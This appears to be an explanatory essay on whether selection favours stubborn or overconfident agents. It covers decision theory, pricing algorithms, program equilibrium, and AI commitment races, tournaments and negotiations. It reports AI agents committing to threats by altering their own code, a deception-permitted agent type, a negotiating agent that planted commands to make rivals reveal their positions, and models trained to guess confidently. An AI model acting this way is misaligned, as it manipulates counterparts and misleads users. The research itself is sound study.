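Some more recent decision theories build commitment into the decision itself. Under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned its present situation. Under functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that output matters, including in other agents' predictions.

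Suppose a firm with accurate beliefs decides in this way, and its rival is an ordinary maximizer that can predict its output. The rival adapts to whatever output the firm's procedure produces, so the firm makes 6 and earns 18, as it would if it moved first. It doesn't make 4.5, because the rival would have predicted that and made 3.75, leaving the firm with 16.875. If the rival can't predict the firm's output and makes 4 regardless, the firm also makes 4.

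Such a firm still maximizes expected utility, but it chooses among policies or procedures instead of single acts. These theories are therefore as much a version of the first defence as of Gauthier's attack. Unlike the first defence, they don't require anyone to hire a manager or take a drug.

Both theories also give a different answer when the firms are alike. Two firms that run the same procedure, and know it, can assume their outputs will be equal. Each then picks 3 units, the best output for two firms that produce the same amount, and avoids the losses of mutual overconfidence. But when the firms run different procedures, each may try to make the other adapt, and neither theory has a settled account of which one will.

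Gauthier ended up recommending the cooperative outcome directly. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Rational Deliberation*, a review of his selected writings, he came to think that a theory based on cooperation should replace the orthodox one. In *Achieving Pareto-Optimality* (2013), he argues that rational agents cooperate to bring about an agreed outcome that nobody could improve on without making someone else worse off, instead of each looking for a best reply. For the two firms, an equal agreement of this kind is 3 units each. So even if Gauthier has refuted the orthodox theory, he has not vindicated overconfidence. A market full of firms that overestimate demand is further from his ideal than a market full of accurate ones. (Buyers, who are not party to the agreement, would disagree.)

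### Does selection favour coherence?

These results don't test coherence itself, because outcomes in the two-firm market are certain once both outputs are known. Rival theories differ from expected utility mainly in how they treat risk. They usually drop the independence axiom, which says that if you prefer one gamble to another, you should still prefer it after both are mixed in the same proportion with a third. People often violate this axiom in experiments.

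von Widekind (2005), in *Evolution of Non-Expected Utility Preferences*, extends Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya's model, in its version with fully visible preferences, to agents who may break it. One of their results carries over unchanged: a stable outcome must be efficient. But the wider range of preferences makes stability possible in games where it was impossible before.

His example is a prisoner's dilemma with a large reward for cheating. Two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 10 while the cooperator gets nothing. Because the 10 is so large, a pair does best on average if each player independently cooperates two-thirds of the time, which earns them 3⅔ each.

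This outcome is unstable when every agent maximizes expected utility. Such an agent randomizes only if it is indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and then it is equally willing to cooperate all the time. A newcomer that cooperates two-thirds of the time could therefore meet residents who always cooperate with it, and earn 5⅓. No other outcome of the game is stable among these agents either.

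Von Widekind's stable population consists of agents who defect against anyone who departs from the two-thirds mixture. Against someone who plays it, they are willing to cooperate any fraction of the time up to two-thirds, so a newcomer never gets more than 3⅔ from them. These preferences violate the independence axiom. An agent that obeyed the axiom and was indifferent between never cooperating and cooperating two-thirds of the time would also be indifferent between either of these and always cooperating.

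He proves that every symmetric game with two players and two actions has a stable outcome once such preferences are possible. In this prisoner's dilemma, a stable population must include some players with these preferences. Selection therefore doesn't always favour expected-utility maximizers, even when they can want anything.

This result is narrow. The agents still have complete and consistent rankings and choose what they rank highest, so they are coherent in a looser sense than expected utility requires. The model also leaves out some of the best-known alternatives to expected utility, such as agents who give extra weight to bad outcomes. Such agents may refuse to randomize, and two of them may then have no equilibrium in which they behave alike. Von Widekind shows that the population could resist newcomers but does not model how it would arise.

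Selection can produce violations even without rivals. Suppose an animal grows its winter coat before the weather is known, and has 10 offspring if the coat suits the winter and 2 if it doesn't. It is indifferent between a winter sure to be cold and one sure to be mild, but an even chance of each gives it only 6 expected offspring, whichever coat it grows. To an observer who sees only its choices between climates, it violates the independence axiom, but it is maximizing expected offspring if we count the coat as part of the choice.

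*Adaptive Preferences* (2024) develops a general model of this kind, in which hidden adjustments lead selection to favour preferences that don't fit expected-utility theory. The model also produces ambiguity aversion, a dislike of gambles with unknown odds, when the odds are unknown for events that affect everyone but known for each individual's own luck.

Sadowski and Sarver (2020) found, in an earlier version titled *Evolution and Ambiguity*, that agents with these preferences stick to their plans when they learn something new. To do so, they cannot judge each choice only by what can still happen. For example, an animal halfway through a mild winter still has the coat it grew in case of a cold one, so what is best for it now depends on a cold winter that did not happen.

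## Would competition among AI agents select for stubborn or overconfident ones?

An AI agent is a program that acts for its owner, for example by setting prices or bargaining with suppliers. Many recent agents run on large language models. An agent can stick to a plan more reliably than a human manager can, because its owner can write the plan into its code.

As before, a stubborn or overconfident agent earns more only if rivals recognize its disposition and give way to it, and if the disposition is hard to fake or quietly drop. For competition to select for such agents, their higher earnings must also lead other owners to buy or copy them.

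### Pricing software that follows a rule

Simple pricing software comes closest to meeting these conditions. An online shop can program a rule such as charging $3 less than a rival. Brookings' *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms* explains that this commits the shop to the rule, because a computer enforces it.

In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2019) collected hourly prices for allergy medicines from the five largest online retailers that sell them. Two retailers could change a price within an hour, one updated prices daily, and two changed them only early on Sunday mornings. The fastest retailers reacted quickly when slower ones changed a price. For the same products, the daily retailer charged 10% more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers charged about 30% more.

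A retailer has little reason to cut its price if it knows a faster rival will respond within hours. Brown and MacKay fitted a model to these retailers and estimate that average prices are 5% higher, and profits 10% higher, than if everyone set prices at the same time. The profit figure comes from the model, not the retailers' accounts. Slow retailers may also charge more for other reasons, such as having customers who don't compare prices.

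Brown and MacKay (2025), in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, asked how much a firm could gain from a pricing rule it rarely changes. In their example, two firms with no costs sell similar products. Each firm's sales are 1 − 0.75 × its own price + 0.5 × its rival's price. Only the first firm has pricing software. The rival knows the software's rule and cares only about its current profit. The table shows the extreme cases, in which the software reacts instantly and the firm never changes the rule.

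| | First firm's price | Rival's price | First firm's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No advantage for either firm** | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| **First firm can commit but isn't faster** | 1.14 | 1.05 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| **First firm is faster but can't commit** | 1.05 | 1.14 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| **First firm is faster and can commit** | 1.93 | 2.15 | 1.21 | 0.76 |
| **Cartel** | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

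In the fourth row, the software charges 1.93 as long as the rival charges 2.15. If the rival charges anything else, the software immediately switches to its ordinary best reply. The rival's best alternative is then to charge 1.14, which earns it 0.76, the same as charging 2.15, so it gains nothing by deviating. The first firm earns more than it would in a cartel, without any agreement from the rival.

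Stubbornness about a single price helps a firm very little here. A firm that commits to a price of 1.14 gains about 0.01, while its rival gains 0.07. A firm gains much more by committing to a rule for how it will respond to its rival.

The rival doesn't even have to know about the rule. Brown and MacKay also consider a rival that sees only its own prices and profits, and keeps adjusting its price in whichever direction seems to raise its profits. When the rival cuts its price, the software quickly lowers its own, so the cut brings in fewer customers than it otherwise would. The rival ends up charging more than the competitive price.

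The firm has to keep its pricing rule fixed to earn 1.21. If it could rewrite the rule every period, it would earn 0.82. Brown and MacKay note that sellers in practice update their pricing rules infrequently, even when the software changes prices many times a day.

### Can rivals tell what a language model will do?

An agent that runs on a language model is harder to inspect than a pricing rule. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, point out that outsiders can often question a deployed model without being able to see its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. An agent may know only that another comes from the same company or model family.

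Even so, a rival can learn things about a model that it could never learn about a new chief executive. Anyone who can buy access to the same model can bargain with it a thousand times before the real negotiation. The company that made the model may also publish the rules the model is meant to follow.

The rival can't see the owner's private instructions, which may make the same model generous in one firm and stubborn in another. The owner can also change them between negotiations. An agent's claim that it never backs down is therefore weak evidence, because an agent that would back down could claim the same thing.

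Agents could avoid this problem by exchanging code. Each side would hand over a short program that makes its decisions, and a third party, such as a trading platform, would run exactly those programs. This helps only if each side can understand the other's program.

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether language models can predict a program's behavior from its code. The models read 239 programs that people had written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. With comments removed and the programs' names hidden, the best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time. It was right 84% of the time when every name in the code was replaced with a meaningless string. Models were less accurate when a program made random choices. The models tested were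 from 2025, and current ones are much better at programming.

### Programs that cooperate on conditions

If agents can read each other's code, a program fixed on a high output won't necessarily do best. Its rivals can see that it won't back down, but their programs can also visibly refuse to give way.

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games between such programs in 2004 and defined program equilibrium, which *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) describes as a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing which program to play. In this equilibrium, neither side can gain by handing in a different program.

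Suppose two players in a prisoner's dilemma get 2 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets -1. If each player submits the program "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, otherwise defect", both cooperate. If one player switches to any other program, the other defects and the player who switched gets at most 0. Cooperation is therefore a program equilibrium, even though defecting gives a player a higher payoff whichever action the other takes.

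This equilibrium is fragile. If one player adds a comment to the code, the programs are no longer identical and both defect, even though the comment doesn't change how the program behaves.

One remedy is to have programs look for a proof of what the other will do. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes programs that can cooperate with partners whose code differs from theirs, but never with one that defects. If each of two programs cooperates when it can prove that the other will, both cooperate, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. To see why, suppose there were a proof that both cooperate. Each program would find it and cooperate, so the proof's conclusion would be true. The logician Martin Löb showed that a formal system that can prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true" can also prove the statement itself. A proof that both programs cooperate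 therefore exists, so both find it and cooperate.

Caspar Oesterheld proposed a simpler method that needs no proofs. His program cooperates with a small probability, say 5%. Otherwise, it simulates the other program and copies its move. When two of these programs meet, the first simulates the second, which simulates the first, and so on. As *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) explains, one of the simulated programs eventually hits the 5% case and cooperates, which ends the chain. This takes 20 steps on average. Every other program in the chain then cooperates too. A program that always defects gets 0.15 on average against Oesterheld's program, compared with 2 for one that cooperates.

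The method is harder with three players because each program has to simulate two others, each of which simulates two more. The number of simulations then grows faster than the 5% chance can end them.

Agents may not need to see each other's full code to cooperate. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) studies agents that see only how similar they are to each other, and builds on the idea that cooperating with a similar enough agent can be worthwhile. This could matter if many owners use the same few models.

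Duclaux and colleagues tested which programs selection favours. They took eight programs, including one that always cooperates and one that always defects, and worked out what each would do against every other. Two of these outcomes depend on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs, so they repeated the analysis with the opposite assumption. They then simulated populations in which programs that earned more than average became more common. Every population ended up cooperating completely, whatever its starting mix, and the program that always defects died out.

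A program that defects unless it can prove that the other will cooperate was part of every fully cooperative equilibrium. Duclaux and colleagues proved that when this program meets one that cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect, the first defects and the second cooperates. The first gets 3 and the second loses 1. When the researchers gave programs only partial information about each other, more transparency led to more cooperation.

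Stubbornness is unlikely to help in the prisoner's dilemma, however, because the best reply to a stubborn defector is to defect. In the two-firm market, a rival that chooses its best reply produces less when it faces a program that always makes 6 units, and that program then earns 18.

A conditional program can do better. Suppose it makes 3 units if it can tell that the other program will also make 3, and otherwise makes 4. Two of these programs earn 18 each. Against the stubborn program, which always makes 6, the conditional program makes 4 and earns 8, while the stubborn program earns 12. The conditional program could have earned 9 with its best reply of 3 units, so it gives up 1 in profit, but it reduces the stubborn program's profit by 6.

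In a population of conditional programs and ordinary best-repliers, a lone stubborn program does worse than the conditional programs once they make up more than a quarter of the population. Below that share, the stubborn program does better than them because it meets enough rivals that give way.

### The race to commit first

A firm can also use a conditional program to make a threat. Suppose its program produces 6 units if its rival produces 0.1, and otherwise produces 12, which brings the price down to zero. A payoff maximizer that reads this program obeys, because it earns 0.59 by obeying and nothing otherwise. The threatening firm then earns 35.4, almost as much as it would earn alone in the market. But if the rival's program produces 4 units whatever it reads, both firms earn nothing.

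The advantage therefore goes to whichever side commits before taking account of the other's commitment. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, warns that this could push advanced AI agents to bind themselves as soon as possible. He is concerned with agents that choose purely by expected consequences. Such agents threaten others when they expect it to work and give in to credible threats.

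An agent gives way to the commitments it has learned about by the time it chooses, so "first" here refers to what the agent knows when it chooses, not to clock time. An agent that binds itself before learning what the other has done can't be influenced this way. The danger is that both agents do this, like two drivers heading towards each other who each throw their steering wheel out the window.

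This can happen even if the agents aren't greedy. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than a standard formula for fair division allows, and the other uses a different formula. When they meet years later, each regards the other's demand as bullying, and their resolutions commit them to a war that neither wanted.

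Pricing software has already produced a harmless collision of this kind. As Brown and MacKay recount, one seller on Amazon set its price for a book at 0.9983 times a rival's price, while the rival set its own at 1.270589 times the first seller's. Each round of updates raised both prices by about 27%, and the book ended up listed at nearly $24 million.

One objection to Kokotajlo is that a clever agent would foresee the disaster and choose a better commitment. He replies that the pressure to commit early makes the agent choose before it has thought for long or learned much about others. Another objection is that threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo answers that an AI agent could bind itself much more firmly than a person can, by altering its own code, and could more easily convince others that it had. Some AI agents might also be harder to retaliate against.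 An agent foolish enough to join such a race might be too foolish to do much harm. Kokotajlo hopes so but doesn't want to rely on it, and he isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem.

A 2025 post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, argued that a superintelligent AI (ASI) could resist outside influence by making its own commitment before simulating the other side. Within days, its author added a note about a potentially fatal flaw, but still thought the proposal might at least keep a small conflict between two commitments from turning into a disaster.

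The two-firm market shows how a commitment could have this property. Suppose a program makes 3 units against any rival that will also make 3, and a tenth of a unit more than its best reply against any other rival. Against a stubborn program that always makes 6, it makes 3.1 units, which lowers its own profit by only 0.01. The stubborn program earns 17.4, less than the 18 it would have earned by making 3. No other fixed output would earn it more than about 17.4 either.

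If two such programs disagree about what is fair and neither accepts the other's offer, each makes about 4.07 units and earns 15.7. That is well below 18 but well above the zero that two stubborn programs earn. A race is much less dangerous if agents commit to mild penalties instead of ruinous ones, but nothing guarantees that they will. A mild penalty also does less to drive out stubborn programs when most rivals still give way.

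### Tournaments between language models

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had language models write programs to play against each other. They gave the model Kimi K2 one of three goals: maximize its score, maximize it without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, or maximize it using deception where that helped. Each program received the opponent's code and then played ten rounds. The model saw the results and the opponent's last program before writing a new one, and did this ten times in each of ten runs.

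The models adjusted to their rivals, as the commitment theory requires. Another language model judged that, from the second program onward, only 9.9% of strategies showed no connection to the opponent's previous program. But the programs themselves relied less on reading the opponent's code over time. The models had already adapted to what they had seen in earlier games.

All three types generally did best against the cooperative type, which the other two exploited moderately. The deceptive type did not do much better than its opponents, even though it was allowed to mislead them.

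Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average scores to calculate which types selection would favour. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the cooperative and deceptive types were each stable once common, so the outcome depended on the starting mix. In the Coin Game, players move around a grid and can collect their own coins or take the opponent's coins, which hurts the opponent. The plain score maximizers took over this game from every starting mix. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperation fared better in the prisoner's dilemma because reciprocating there takes only a few lines of code, while the Coin Game also requires a program to plan its movements.

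These results show that selection among language-model agents doesn't always favour those with the simplest selfish goal. They provide little evidence about stubbornness, because none of the three types had instructions to hold a position whatever the opponent did.

The closest thing to a test of tough bargaining is a contest in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for a negotiating agent. Every agent then negotiated against every other, which produced about 120,000 negotiations. In one scenario the agents haggled over the price of a chair. In the others, a landlord bargained with a tenant and a recruiter with a job candidate, and both sides could gain by trading concessions on different issues. All the agents ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, so the differences between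 them came from their instructions.

Vaccaro and colleagues had another model rate how much each set of instructions emphasized warmth and dominance. Warm agents reached deals more often than colder ones. They got less from each deal, but in the scenarios with several issues they still earned more overall because they so rarely failed to reach one. Dominant agents got more from their deals, but the two sides created less total value. Dominance did not significantly affect how often agents reached a deal.

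Dominant agents hedged less, which might signal resolve, so their gains may have come from rivals giving way. But they also asked more direct questions, which could have given them better information. People also chose their own instructions, so the dominant agents may have differed from the others in ways unrelated to dominance.

The agent that claimed the most value put commands in its messages that made opposing agents reveal their bargaining positions, then pressed them for better terms. It ranked in the bottom 4% of all agents on opponents' ratings of the experience. The agent with the best combined results prepared at length before each negotiation and had safeguards against revealing its plans. It reached a deal 81% of the time and ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed and the 97th for the impression it left on opponents. Hiding its plans helped it succeed, whereas a commitment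 strategy depends on opponents knowing the plan.

The contest scored agents partly on the impression they made, which favoured pleasant ones. Each negotiation was also independent of the others, so no agent could build a reputation for never backing down.

### What buyers and training reward

Buyers may not judge agents by their average earnings across all negotiations. Suppose two sides have 100 to divide. A warm agent reaches a deal 80% of the time and gets 48 from each deal, while a cold agent reaches a deal 60% of the time and gets 60. The warm agent averages 38.4 per negotiation and the cold one 36, but a buyer who looks only at completed deals will choose the cold one.

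Selling more copies of a stubborn agent also reduces its advantage, because the copies meet each other more often. The same thing happened to the firms that always made 6 units in the two-firm market. The company selling the agent may not notice the decline if it advertises results from when the agent was rare.

Training is another kind of selection. Developers adjust a model so that it scores higher on the tasks they set, which may not involve a rival. If the task is a quiz that counts only correct answers, a guess with a 10% chance of being right adds 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance adds nothing. A model trained this way will learn to guess. If the quiz also subtracts a point for each wrong answer, the same guess loses 0.8 points on average, and guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right.

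Current models still guess, though some do so much less than others. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge by the independent evaluation company Artificial Analysis, calculates a "hallucination rate". This is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined to answer. In autumn 2026, the three lowest rates among the models the company compared were 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon and 14% for Command A+.

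Buyers who compare models by a single overall score would hardly notice a difference in hallucination rates. According to the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, the current version of Artificial Analysis's overall index weights accuracy on this test at 10% and not hallucinating at 5%. If two models are otherwise equal, a gap of 50 percentage points between their hallucination rates would separate their index scores by only 2.5 points out of 100. A model can easily make up that difference by being better at programming.

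So overconfident answers persist in a competitive market, but not because of commitment, since a quiz has no rival who could give way. A user who receives a confident wrong answer is more like the employers who mistook applicants' confidence for ability, and would be better off knowing about the overconfidence.

A high guessing rate doesn't prove that a model holds a false belief either. The model may give an answer it rates as unlikely because training rewarded it for answering. If it overrates the accuracy of its information, its error is overprecision, the same error that helped one of two funds in Kyle and Wang's market. To test whether overprecision helps AI agents in the same way, researchers could have a model with a high guessing rate trade or bargain against rivals, tell only some of the rivals about the rate, and see whether those rivals give up more than the others.
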